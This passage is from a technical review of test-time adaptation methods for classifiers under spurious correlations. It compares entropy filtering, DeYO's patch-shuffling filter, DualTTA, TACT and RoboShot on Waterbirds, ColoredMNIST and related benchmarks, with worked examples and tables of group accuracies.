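The second used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction, on images with extremely low entropy. The heat was mainly on the bird when the prediction was correct, but more of it was on the background when the prediction was wrong. These maps are examples, with no count of how often the pattern occurs, but they are consistent with the background causing the confident errors.

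The third analysis quantifies the problem with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted images (the risk) against the share of images accepted (the coverage). Images are accepted in order from most to least trustworthy according to some score. A good score places misclassified images near the end, so the area under the curve is small. A random ranking gives the same expected error rate at every coverage, so the area is about equal to the group's overall error rate, which is about 35% for a group with 64.90% accuracy.

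| Score used to rank the worst group | Area under the curve (%) |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 56.30 |
| Change in prediction after mild alterations (AugMix) | 35.58 |
| Change after shuffling pixels | 20.71 |
| Change after shuffling patches | 14.75 |
| Change after covering the centre | 13.77 |

Ranking this group's samples by entropy worked much worse than ranking them at random. The other rows use versions of PLPD, and the three that destroy the object's shape worked far better.

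The AugMix row helps explain the results for MEMO, which also uses AugMix to make its copies. AugMix alters an image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, but leaves the bird and background recognisable. A prediction based on water can therefore stay the same across all the copies, and in this group its stability was no more informative than chance. SENTRY's consistency check has the same weakness whenever the alterations leave the background in place.

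These figures describe only the worst group, and an adaptation method does not know which group an image belongs to. Across the whole test set, confident predictions may still be right more often than uncertain ones, because the aligned images are easy. But an entropy filter keeps many of these aligned images along with the confident mistakes, and adapting on the aligned images strengthens the model's reliance on both background and shape. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that confident errors can pass such filters and reinforce spurious predictions.

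In a separate set of runs, the DeYO paper tested the filter directly by adding an entropy filter to Tent, which lowered Tent's score on Waterbirds from 55.29% to 54.87%. The table labels these figures as averages, but they match the paper's worst-group scores. The filter therefore failed to protect the minority groups, although it did them little further harm.

### Statistics or gradient steps?

The three analyses show that entropy is a poor basis for choosing images in the worst group, but they all concern the model before adaptation, so they do not show that learning from those images caused the loss of accuracy. The gradient steps may also have been too small to cause it. In the linear theory, near-certain predictions produce very small updates, and the DeYO paper reports that its models gave mostly such predictions on these two datasets. On Waterbirds, Tent took only 91 steps, one for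 each batch of the test set, at a learning rate of 0.00025. The new normalization statistics, in contrast, take full effect in the first batch.

A simple example shows how they could hurt waterbirds on land. Suppose a channel equals 1 when the background is water and 0 when it is land. Water appears in about 26% of the Waterbirds training images but in half the test images. Before γ and β are applied, the channel has these values:

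| Background | With training statistics | With test statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Water | +1.69 | +1.00 |
| Land | −0.59 | −1.00 |

A land background now counts more strongly towards "landbird", and a water background less strongly towards "waterbird". This hurts waterbirds on land and helps landbirds on water, even though no learned parameter has changed. The backgrounds look the same as they did in training, but the normalisation responds to a change in how common they are as if their appearance had changed. *Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (2021) similarly argues that, when image styles shift, replacing the statistics reduces the shift but "perturbs the discriminative structures", the differences that the model uses to tell classes apart.

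The DeYO comparison cannot test this explanation because it has no run that uses new statistics without gradient steps. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes such a run on Waterbirds, also with a ResNet-50 but with a different source model.

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 92.14 | 70.87 |
| New statistics only | 91.20 | 61.78 |
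| Tent | 91.66 | 63.50 |
| EATA | 91.53 | 63.14 |
| SAR | 91.27 | 62.10 |
| MEMO | 92.47 | 64.69 |
| NOTE | 90.22 | 41.12 |

Replacing the statistics lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.1 points. Tent, which also replaces them, finished 1.7 points above replacement alone, EATA 1.4 and SAR 0.3. So in this experiment the new statistics account for the whole loss, and the gradient steps recovered a little of it. Almost all of the loss was in one group. If the averages are over all test images, the worst group must be one of the waterbird groups, and accuracy on the other three groups combined stayed at about 95%.

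NOTE, a method for test streams in which successive images are related, did the most harm. Like SENTRY, MEMO raised the average score but lowered the worst-group score in the DeYO comparison.

The experiment is a limited test of gradient steps. Chen, Du and colleagues mostly used default settings, which may have kept the steps very small. On CIFAR-10-C, EATA's average accuracy was 74.04%, against 74.03% with new statistics alone. They also did not try Tent's gradient steps with the training statistics left in place, and the steps might behave differently if the new statistics had not already done damage. The effect of the steps may also depend on the source model. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that, on corrupted images, Tent's advantage over new statistics alone was largest where the source model was failing badly, and a Waterbirds model with 92%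 average accuracy is far from failing.

The DeYO scores nevertheless fit the same explanation on Waterbirds. Tent, EATA and SAR choose their images differently but lost similar amounts in the worst group (10.8, 12.5 and 11.5 points). A change shared by all three would produce this pattern, and the new statistics are the obvious candidate.

On ColoredMNIST the losses varied much more between methods, at 10.3 points for Tent, 7.7 for SAR and 2.1 for EATA. The argument about common and rare backgrounds does not apply here, because the two classes are nearly equal in size. About half the digits are therefore red and half green in both training and test data, and the mean of a simple colour channel hardly changes. EATA, which lost the least, limits how far the parameters can drift. This suggests that the gradient steps were the main cause, although statistics for features that combine colour and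 shape could still change.

Chen, Du and colleagues did not use ColoredMNIST, so their experiment cannot confirm this. An older result gives some reason to think that new statistics are less harmful on that dataset. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (2019) trained a batch-normalised network on another version of coloured MNIST. The network's accuracy on the shifted test set varied widely from one training pass to the next, and recalculating the statistics on test data made it more stable. But the experiment measured overall accuracy, not accuracy by group.

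A network without batch normalisation would isolate the effect of the gradient steps. Group and layer normalisation calculate their statistics from each image alone, in training and in use, so adaptation has no stored statistics to replace. When test images arrive sorted by class, the statistics used by batch normalisation reflect the class in each batch. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* reports that, on ImageNet-C images sorted this way, Tent consistently fails with batch normalisation but works for many types of corruption with group or layer normalisation. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) also found networks with group or layer normalisation more stable under adaptation.

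The DeYO comparison used batch normalisation for both ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) repeated this set-up with newer methods but reported only average accuracy.

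## Experiments that select test images by transforming them

On Waterbirds, the most confident predictions in the worst group were the least accurate, so a filter based on confidence alone lets many mistakes through. DeYO (Destroy Your Object) also tests whether a prediction depends on the object's shape, by scrambling the shape and learning only from images where the model's confidence in its prediction drops. DeYO raised worst-group accuracy on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds, while all five entropy-based methods in the same comparison lowered it.

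### From prediction to update

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* describes the method, which repeats these steps for each batch of test images:

1. Predict a class for each image x. This is the pseudo-label ŷ. Calculate the entropy H(x) of the prediction.
2. Drop the image if its entropy is above a threshold.
3. Cut each remaining image into a 4 × 4 grid of patches and shuffle them to make a second image, x′.
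4. Run the model on x′ and calculate the pseudo-label probability difference (PLPD), which is how far the probability of ŷ has fallen.
5. Drop the image if its PLPD is below a second threshold.
6. Give each image that is left a weight w(x), and take a gradient step that lowers the weighted entropy.

The formulas are

PLPD(x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x′)

w(x) = exp(H₀ − H(x)) + exp(PLPD(x))

loss = sum of w(x) × H(x) over the images kept.

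The entropy threshold is normally 0.5 × ln C for C classes, and the constant H₀ is 0.4 × ln C. With two classes these are 0.347 and 0.277, so an image passes the entropy filter if the model is at least 89% confident. The PLPD threshold is 0.5 on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST. DeYO takes only a little longer to run than EATA, at 114 seconds compared with 97 on 50,000 noisy ImageNet photographs.

Suppose the model classifies a photograph of a duck on a lake as a waterbird with probability 0.97. The entropy is 0.13, well under the limit. Shuffling makes the duck unrecognisable, but the patches still show water, and the probability falls only to 0.93. The PLPD is 0.04, so DeYO drops the image even though the prediction was confident and correct.

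A second photograph shows a gull in a wood, and the model classifies it as a waterbird with probability 0.90. The entropy is 0.325, just under the limit. After shuffling, the patches show mostly trees and the probability falls to 0.25. The PLPD is 0.65, so DeYO keeps the image and gives it a weight of

exp(0.277 − 0.325) + exp(0.65) = 0.95 + 1.92 = 2.87.

### Which images pass the filter

With two classes, an image passes a PLPD threshold of 0.5 only if shuffling changes its predicted class. The pseudo-label's probability cannot exceed 1 on the original image, so it must be below 0.5 on the shuffled one.

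The two-feature bird classifier from the theory section shows what this does. In this example, shuffling sets the shape feature to zero and leaves the background alone, which is also how the DeYO paper models it. The weights are larger than before because real networks give near-certain predictions on these datasets.

| Weights (shape, background) | Image | Prediction | Probability before shuffling | After shuffling | PLPD |
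|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | aligned | correct | 0.9999 | 0.953 | 0.05 |
| 6, 3 | conflicting | correct | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.91 |
| 3, 6 | aligned | correct | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 3, 6 | conflicting | wrong | 0.953 | 0.998 | −0.04 |

The filter keeps only the conflicting images that the model classifies correctly. An entropy-minimization step on such an image raises the shape weight and lowers the background weight, which is the correction we want. The filter removes the images that the model confidently misclassifies. It also removes the aligned images, which would have raised both weights.

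The last row shows that if a model follows the background on every conflicting image, no image passes and DeYO leaves the model unchanged. DeYO can therefore only increase a model's existing use of shape. Both source models in the DeYO experiments already used shape to some extent, since they classified some images in every group correctly.

Nguyen Phuong and colleagues reran DeYO on ColoredMNIST and found that it learned from 18.8% of the test images. The pseudo-label was correct for about three-quarters of those images, whereas in the two-feature classifier it would have been correct for all of them.

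### DeYO's scores

On ColoredMNIST, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.05% to 67.39% and average accuracy from 63.40% to 78.24%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.90% to 73.92% and average accuracy from 83.16% to 87.42%.

On ColoredMNIST, a worst-group score this high also rules out the possibility that the model merely reversed its colour rule.

We can say more if the reported average is a plain mean of the four group accuracies. The unadapted scores suggested that it is, and Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, whose unadapted scores on this dataset are almost identical, describe their average as one taken across the groups. If so, the mean accuracies on aligned and conflicting digits must add up to 2 × 78.24, or 156.5. Neither can be below 67.4, so neither can be above 89.1, and the gap between them is at most 21.7 points. Before adaptation the gap was about 73 points, assuming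 the aligned digits scored close to 100%. On that assumption, accuracy on the aligned digits fell by at least 11 points, as we would expect if the network no longer benefits from colour.

The same reading removes the earlier doubt that the labels in this version are clean. When all four groups count equally, a classifier gains nothing by reversing the colour rule, so with noisy labels none could be expected to average more than 75%, but DeYO averaged more than that.

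On Waterbirds the gain over the unadapted score is smaller, but it may understate the effect of DeYO's gradient steps. Changing the normalisation statistics alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.1 points in another network of this type. If the same change lowered DeYO's worst-group accuracy to about Tent's level of 54%, the gradient steps on the selected images then raised it by nearly 20 points.

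### Which parts of DeYO matter

The researchers tested all sixteen combinations of the two filters and the two weight terms on Waterbirds. The scores below appear to be worst-group accuracies.

| Terms in the weight | No filter | Entropy filter | PLPD filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.29 | 54.87 | 66.58 | 62.62 |
| Entropy | 55.23 | 54.87 | 66.42 | 63.30 |
| PLPD | 58.46 | 56.90 | 72.88 | 70.33 |
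| Both | 59.97 | 57.57 | 75.95 | 73.14 |

The PLPD filter makes the largest difference, adding 11.3 points to plain Tent. The entropy filter lowers the score in all eight comparisons, and the best combination, at 75.95%, doesn't include it. On ImageNet-C, adding the entropy filter to the PLPD filter barely changes the average, which rises from 48.44% to 48.60%.

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* takes the Waterbirds result as further evidence that entropy is unreliable under spurious correlations. The size of the gradient step may also explain the result. In a linear classifier, the step is largest when the model is 82% confident, and the entropy filter drops every image below 89%. Among images that have passed the PLPD filter, the entropy filter therefore discards some that would change the weights most.

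Step size may also explain why the PLPD term in the weight helps so much. Every image that passes the PLPD filter has a PLPD between 0.5 and 1, so this term lies between 1.65 and 2.72. An unweighted image has a weight of 1, so using the PLPD term as the weight roughly doubles every step, but it changes the relative importance of the images much less. The entropy term is never above 1.32 and makes almost no difference by itself. Using both terms produces the largest steps and the highest score. The filter may therefore select the useful images while the weights mainly act as a higher learning rate. A run with the PLPD filter, no weights and a higher learning rate could test this.

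DeYO drops so many Waterbirds images that the researchers multiplied its learning rate by five, from 0.00025 to 0.00125. On ColoredMNIST, they turned the entropy filter off and raised H₀ from 0.4 × ln 2 to ln 2. They used a PLPD threshold of 0.5 for both datasets but 0.3 or 0.2 elsewhere, arguing that a two-class model needs a larger threshold than one with 1,000 classes.

How much depends on these choices? For Waterbirds, the researchers varied the main settings one at a time.

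| Setting | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle patches, 4 × 4 grid, threshold 0.5 (the standard settings) | 88.16 | 74.18 |
| Shuffle single pixels | 85.84 | 65.42 |
| Cover the centre | 87.69 | 73.55 |
| 2 × 2 grid | 86.98 | 74.96 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 87.26 | 75.43 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 87.40 | 72.14 |
| Threshold 0.0 | 84.54 | 58.84 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 87.31 | 71.67 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 87.59 | 74.02 |

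The standard settings have the best average on the test images, and the researchers may have chosen them on that basis. But worst-group accuracy is above 71% at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.7, so the gain over the unadapted model does not depend on a precise threshold.

A threshold of zero removes only the images on which shuffling leaves the prediction unchanged or strengthens it. In the two-feature classifier, this excludes the confident mistakes but lets the aligned images back in. At this threshold, worst-group accuracy was 58.84%, below the unadapted model's 64.90%. Removing mistakes was apparently not enough to improve on the unadapted model, and much of DeYO's benefit may come from ignoring the aligned images.

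Shuffling single pixels worked much worse than shuffling patches, probably because it also destroys the background. A prediction based on water then collapses too, so the image can pass the filter. Covering the centre worked almost as well as shuffling patches, partly because the birds in Waterbirds are in the middle of the picture.

The worst group in these runs must have been waterbirds, almost certainly waterbirds on land. Apart from a rounding difference in one score, each worst-group score corresponds to a whole number of images out of 639, which is just short of the 642 images in each waterbird group and far from the 2,255 in each landbird group.

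### DualTTA: a second transformation

DeYO does not train the model on images it rejects. DualTTA, which Nguyen Phuong and colleagues published in April 2026, also trains on images it flags as misclassified, by making the model less confident about them. It selects these images using two transformations. One is DeYO's patch shuffling, which should change the prediction if the model relies on the object. The other changes an image's style but keeps its content, which should not change a sound prediction.

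The style change takes place inside the network. In a ResNet, DualTTA takes the output of the first layer and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the image. It adds random noise to both, scaled by how much they vary across the batch, and then rescales the channel to match the new values:

new value = (old value − old mean) × (new deviation / old deviation) + new mean.

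The spatial pattern within each channel survives, while properties such as colour and contrast change. The rest of the network then makes a new prediction. DualTTA measures how far the predicted class's probability falls under each transformation and sorts the images accordingly:

- If the probability falls by more than 0.4 under shuffling and by less than 0.7 under the style change, the prediction is likely correct, and DualTTA lowers its entropy.
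- If the probability falls by less than 0.4 under shuffling and by more than 0.7 under the style change, the prediction is likely wrong, and DualTTA raises its entropy.
- DualTTA ignores all other images.

The loss is the weighted entropy of the likely correct images minus half the weighted entropy of the likely wrong ones. Both kinds of image get more weight when the model is confident, but there is no entropy filter. The thresholds are the same for every dataset.

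In the two-feature classifier, raising entropy reverses the usual step. For a conflicting image that the model misclassifies because of its background, the reversed step lowers the background weight and raises the shape weight. Unlike DeYO, DualTTA could therefore begin to correct a model that follows the background everywhere, but only if the style change disturbs the spurious attribute enough to flip the prediction.

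| Method | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.46 | 20.14 | 81.81 | 62.90 |
| DeYO, rerun | 77.98 | 65.59 | 87.17 | 71.98 |
| DualTTA | 82.12 | 68.82 | 88.44 | 72.53 |

The rerun is useful evidence for DeYO because a different research team found worst-group gains close to the original ones. The gains were 45.5 points on ColoredMNIST (originally 47.3) and 9.1 points on Waterbirds (originally 9.0).

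DualTTA's advantage is smaller. Its worst-group accuracy is higher than that of the rerun of DeYO by 3.23 points on ColoredMNIST and 0.55 points on Waterbirds. If the worst group is again waterbirds on land, 0.55 points is three or four birds. The learning rate may account for some of this advantage. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues list a single rate of 0.0005 for these networks, and if they also used it for DeYO on Waterbirds, DeYO ran at less than half the rate its designers had chosen. Dropping the entropy filter may also have contributed, since that change alone improved DeYO by 2.8 points in its ablation.

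The difference between the datasets is consistent with how the style change works. A digit's colour mainly affects the means of a few early channels, so adding noise to those means can recolour the digit and expose a prediction that depends on colour. Water and forest backgrounds also differ in texture, and much of that difference remains when the means and standard deviations change, so the style change should be a weaker test of whether a prediction depends on the background.

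Nguyen Phuong and colleagues tested the parts of DualTTA on ColoredMNIST, but they report only average accuracy:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full DualTTA | 82.12 |
| Without raising entropy on likely wrong images | 80.65 |
| Without the style change | 79.17 |
| Without patch shuffling | 74.63 |

Patch shuffling contributes the most, as it did in DeYO. Raising entropy on likely wrong images also helped the older methods, by 1.2 points for DeYO and 1.7 for EATA. In the paper's text, the gain from patch shuffling on Waterbirds is 4.19 points. That figure may be too high, because several gains in the text are larger than the differences in the paper's tables, in one case by a full point.

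DualTTA also learns from more of the test set. On ColoredMNIST it used 33.1% of the test images, against 18.8% for DeYO. Correctly judged images made up 27.3% of the test set for DualTTA and 14.4% for DeYO, where judging an image likely wrong counts as correct if the model's prediction was wrong. DualTTA misjudged 18% of the images it used, against 23% for DeYO. But because it used many more images, those it misjudged made up a larger share of the whole test set, 5.8% against 4.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that DualTTA misuses a much smaller fraction than DeYO.

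It is also unclear whether DualTTA's extra accuracy on ColoredMNIST comes from further reducing the network's reliance on colour or from improving its reading of digits of either colour. If the averages are plain means of the groups, the gap between aligned and conflicting digits is at most 24.8 points after the DeYO rerun and at most 26.6 points after DualTTA, but the true gaps may be much smaller.

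### Keeping several adapted models

Both methods still end with a single adapted model. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, from July 2026, argues that this is risky because very different models can have equally low entropy. The researchers ran DeYO five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, adapting to one image at a time and changing only the random seed between runs. Final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

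The method starts with three copies of the source model's normalisation parameters, which share the rest of the network. It updates each copy to lower prediction entropy on the images left after a filter removes harmful examples. An extra loss term keeps the copies different from one another, and the final prediction combines all three. Prediction takes about three times as much computation as with a single model.

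The researchers tried several versions of the extra term. One rewards copies for making different predictions. The most successful one compares the copies' gradients with respect to the input image, which indicate the parts of the image each copy is sensitive to. It is meant to penalise copies whose gradients point the same way. The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward agreement instead, but the description makes the intention clear.

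On ImageNet-C with one image at a time, this version improved on DeYO's average accuracy by 3.2 points with a vision transformer and by 2.5 points with a ResNet. Much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding occasional collapses. Across seven types of noise and blur, Tent with the gradient term averaged 53.63%, against 52.87% for DeYO. It beat DeYO on only one of the seven, zoom blur, where DeYO is unstable and the difference was 14 points.

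The researchers report only averages for ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds, so the effect on the minority groups is unknown. There is reason to expect this method to help less than a better filter would. One copy may come to rely on the bird and another on the background, but the method doesn't identify which is right. If two of the three copies rely on the background, the average of their predictions will usually follow it too. Diversity makes the right solution more likely to be among the copies, but selecting it still requires another source of information.

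### When shape is the wrong feature

DeYO and DualTTA get that information from patch shuffling, so they assume that shape is reliable and that any feature that survives shuffling is suspect. Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST were both built in a way that makes this true. If we kept the Waterbirds photographs but asked the model to name the background, the bird would become the spurious attribute. DeYO would still drop the images that the model classifies by their water or trees and keep those where the bird outweighs the background. Among the kept images, the model would misclassify all those whose bird and background conflict, and each adaptation step would strengthen its reliance on birds.

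Neither method needs group labels, but choosing the transformation takes the same kind of knowledge as those labels provide. The decision to shuffle patches, for example, depends on knowing that backgrounds are misleading and shapes are not. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* partly acknowledges this, saying that it is difficult to capture every reliable feature and choosing shape as a prominent one that is certain to be reliable. It also warns that covering the middle of the image may fail when the object is very large or off-centre.

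Less extreme cases can also cause errors. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues argue that patch shuffling is a poor filter for classes that are easier to recognise by texture or fine detail than by outline. They give examples from PACS and Office-Home, which mix photographs with drawings and other styles. A bird's plumage can fit inside a single patch, so a model that correctly uses it will give the same answer after shuffling, and DeYO will discard the image.

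The opposite error occurs when the spurious attribute has its own shape. Suppose most photographs of one class contain a fence, a logo or a printed caption. Shuffling breaks these up along with the object, so a prediction based on the caption also weakens, and the method selects the image as if the prediction depended on the object.

Shuffled images are also unlike anything in the training data, so a network may classify them arbitrarily. Waterbirds has more than three landbirds for every waterbird in its training set, so a model trained on it might classify most shuffled images as landbirds. Every confident "waterbird" prediction would then pass the filter and hardly any "landbird" prediction would, whatever the predictions were based on. Adapting on the selected images could make the model predict "waterbird" more often, which would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land without reducing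 the model's reliance on the background. The rise in DeYO's average accuracy suggests that this is not the whole explanation, but measuring how much it contributes would require accuracies for all four groups.

There is some evidence that PLPD is informative beyond these two datasets. On ImageNet photographs with heavy noise, the unadapted model was right on 49.1% of the images that passed both filters and 33.5% of those that passed only the entropy filter. Shape helped identify correct pseudo-labels there too, but about half of the images that DeYO would have selected at the start still had the wrong one.

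## Experiments that remove a spurious direction from the representation

DeYO and DualTTA choose which images to learn from and then change the network a little with each batch. Another family of methods leaves the network's weights alone and corrects each prediction directly. Just before its final layer, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers, the representation. If the spurious attribute varies along one direction in that space, a method can subtract the part of the representation that lies along it. With z for the representation and e for a direction of length 1, the corrected representation is

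ẑ = z − (z · e)e.

Suppose a classifier has two features, background and shape, each with a weight of 1, and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. A waterbird on land has a background value of −3 and a shape value of +1, so its score is −2 and the classifier gets it wrong. Removing the background direction changes the representation from (−3, 1) to (0, 1), which raises the score to +1 and corrects the prediction.

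Because this step does not depend on the model's own prediction, it can correct even a classifier that follows the background on every conflicting image, if the representation contains the shape. DeYO would leave such a classifier unchanged.

Removing a direction can also cause errors. A waterbird with an indistinct shape, photographed on water, might have a background value of +3 and a shape value of −0.5. Its score is +2.5 before the background direction is removed and −0.5 after, because only the background favored the correct class. The result also depends on finding the right direction, since a method that removes the shape direction by mistake lowers the score of the waterbird on land from −2 to −3.

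### TACT

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, find the direction by varying the attribute on purpose. Their method, TACT, handles each test example as follows:

1. Make n altered copies that change the spurious attribute but keep whatever determines the label.
2. Run the network on the original and the copies, and collect the representations.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and take the top m directions.
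4. Subtract the example's projections on those directions from its representation.
5. Do the same to the class prototypes. A prototype is the list of final-layer weights for one class, and its dot product with the representation is the score for that class.
6. Average the trimmed prototypes over all batches so far, and predict the class whose average prototype gives the highest score.

The original score is the sum of R, the part from the removed directions, and K, the part from the remaining directions, where positive values favour the true class. TACT corrects an error if R is negative, K is positive and R is larger in magnitude, as in the bird example, where R is −3 and K is +1. A correct answer stays correct if R is zero or negative, because K must then be positive. If R is positive, the answer stays correct only if K is also positive. The paper expresses this by comparing the model with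 an ideal classifier that uses only causal features. Enough causal information must remain after the directions are removed, and the model must agree with the ideal classifier on what is left. These results ignore the averaging of prototypes, and checking the conditions on a given example requires its label.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested TACT on five datasets, but not on ColoredMNIST or Waterbirds. The closest substitute is CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or not. In its training data, toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the source model and measured worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by demographic mention and toxicity.

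On the toxic-comment dataset, TACT raised worst-group accuracy from 55.38% to 71.80%. Tent left it at 55.38%, and SHOT, which retrains the network's feature extractor on its own predictions, lowered it to 13.93%. No other existing method with a score exceeded 56.56%. SHOT's loss also favours spreading predictions evenly across the classes, which could explain the drop if toxic comments are rare. Tent's unchanged score may mean only that its updates were tiny. The researchers chose every method's settings using test labels, so if larger learning rates lowered Tent's accuracy, they would have selected one too small to have any effect.

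Trimming only the representation brought the score to 67.84%. Trimming the prototypes along the same directions would not raise the score by itself, because the trimmed representation has no component along those directions. The further rise to 71.80% must come from the averaging, which also removes directions found on other comments.

TACT used information that Tent did not. It alters copies of a comment by adding a sentence from a list of 80 written by ChatGPT. Each sentence neutrally mentions all the groups of one kind, for example both women and men, or Christians, Muslims and followers of other faiths. Whoever designed this list already knew which attribute was spurious. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues used the same sentences to train a source model, it reached 64.60% without any adaptation, an improvement more than half as large as TACT's gain. TACT then raised that model to 68.84%. With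 BERT, a larger language model that started at 67.62%, TACT's gain was only 2.1 points.

An unsuitable alteration can lower accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for ImageNet models, random colour changes reduced TACT's accuracy from 62.97% to 61.88%. When the researchers used two general-purpose sets of image alterations on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, removing the first principal component made the model worse, perhaps because that component held information about the tumour. The model improved when they started from the second component instead, but someone without labels would not have known to do this. They advise choosing the alterations using a small labelled sample of test data.

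On ColoredMNIST, the natural way to alter the images would be to recolour each digit. Waterbirds would be harder, because putting new backgrounds behind an unchanged bird requires the bird's outline. DeYO's patch shuffling would not help here, because the copies would differ mainly in shape, so TACT would remove shape instead of background. TACT is also slow. On 724 bird recordings, it took 112 seconds with 128 copies per recording, whereas T3A, which only adjusts the prototypes, took under 8.

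### Text as a source of directions

The direct evidence on Waterbirds comes from CLIP and similar models, which learn from images paired with captions. CLIP's image and text encoders produce representations, usually called embeddings, in the same space. CLIP can classify a bird without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a landbird" and "a waterbird" and choosing the closer phrase.

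CLIP evidently learned a similar shortcut from its training on captioned images. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how far each group of Waterbirds images lies from the phrase "a photo of a waterbird" in a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14. On average, images of landbirds on water were closer to that phrase than images of waterbirds on land.

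Because images and text share an embedding space, text can supply the spurious direction without any altered images. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboShot, which asks a language model to list the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds. If the list contains "water background" and "land background", RoboShot subtracts one phrase's embedding from the other's and removes the resulting direction from the image embedding. It then asks for the true differences, such as beak length, and doubles the image embedding's component along the direction derived from them. RoboShot is a borderline case of test-time adaptation because it corrects outputs during use but fixes all these directions before the first test image arrives, so it learns nothing from the test data.

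The direction does not have to be exact. In an example from the paper, the embedding of a landbird over water is 0.7 parts water and 0.3 parts landbird, and each class embedding is 0.4 parts background and 0.6 parts bird. The image scores +0.1 for waterbird and −0.1 for landbird. If the direction obtained from the language model's answer is contaminated, with 0.9 parts water and 0.1 parts landbird, removing it leaves −0.02 parts water and 0.22 parts landbird. The scores become −0.14 for waterbird and +0.14 for landbird, so the prediction changes to landbird. A theorem in the paper bounds how much of the spurious component remains on average, and this bound falls to zero as the noise in the text direction falls to zero.

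The RoboShot experiments on Waterbirds used two sizes of CLIP and two similar models, AltCLIP and ALIGN. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy when RoboShot only removes the spurious directions and when it only strengthens the useful ones.

| Model | Average, before → after | Worst group, before → after | Removal only | Strengthening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.7 → 82.0 | 27.9 → 54.4 | 50.4 | 30.2 |
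| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.7 → 79.9 | 27.3 → 45.2 | 35.8 | 29.8 |
| AltCLIP | 90.1 → 78.5 | 35.8 → 54.8 | 59.0 | 35.2 |
| ALIGN | 72.0 → 50.9 | 50.3 → 41.0 | 41.6 | 56.4 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 18 to 27 points in three of the four models, and most of the gain for the smaller CLIP model came from removing the spurious direction. But the starting scores were very low. Even after correction, none of these models reached the 64.90% that the DeYO experiments reported for an unadapted network trained on Waterbirds.

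Correction raised the larger CLIP model's accuracy on its worst group but lowered it considerably on the other three. Before correction, the model averaged 88.7% overall and 27.3% on its worst group. That group must have been one of the waterbird groups, because a landbird group at 27.3% would have kept the average below 72%. The other three groups together were therefore at about 96%. After correction, their accuracy was at most 84%.

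ALIGN's worst-group accuracy also fell, and its average accuracy dropped almost to chance. Adila and colleagues found that the spurious and useful directions are hard to tell apart in ALIGN's text space, so removing one also removes much of the other. They also measured each image's distance from the class boundary. As in the two-feature example, removal moved conflicting images towards the correct side and aligned images towards the wrong one. In ALIGN, the losses outweighed the gains.

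RoboShot does not need anyone to name the attribute, but its accuracy depends on which language model supplies the answer. For the smaller CLIP model, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with directions from ChatGPT, 39.9% with GPT-2, 36.5% with LLaMA and 32.4% with Flan-T5. Waterbirds is a standard example in research on spurious correlations, so the answer may have been in ChatGPT's training data, and a less familiar task would be a stricter test.

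Naming the attribute is not enough either. In a separate experiment with CLIP, removing only the directions for "land" and "water" raised worst-group accuracy from 29.6% to 31.5%. The researchers then asked a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaged their embeddings. Removing these averaged directions brought worst-group accuracy to 55.1%, though average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%. Their explanation is that the embedding of "land" also contains things that often appear with land, such as sky and cattle, and that averaging cancels much of this.

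### Projection, translation and density

Orth-Cali (Chuang et al., 2023) makes the class embeddings orthogonal to the spurious directions and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. For a single direction e, this gives the same scores as projecting the image embedding z, apart from any rescaling, because (z − (z · e)e) · c equals z · (c − (c · e)e) for any class embedding c. Orth-Cali differs from RoboShot mainly in where the directions come from. According to Adila and colleagues, a person has to specify them for Orth-Cali.

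*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) introduces TIE, which translates the image embedding instead of projecting it. The spurious direction again comes from text prompts, and Lu and colleagues derive that this is the best direction to move along. Projection gives all images the same value of the attribute, whereas translation shifts a set of images by the same amount and so preserves the distances between them. In the two-feature example, a shift of +3 along the background axis would move every bird with a background value of −3 to 0.

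Images of birds on water need the opposite shift, so applying the method requires knowing each image's background. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues point out that TIE assumes these attribute labels are available for the test images, while most test-time methods are not given them. A variant called TIE* does not need the labels, but its user still has to describe the possible attributes in prompts. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also note that translation methods need a scaling factor for each dataset, calibrated on training data.

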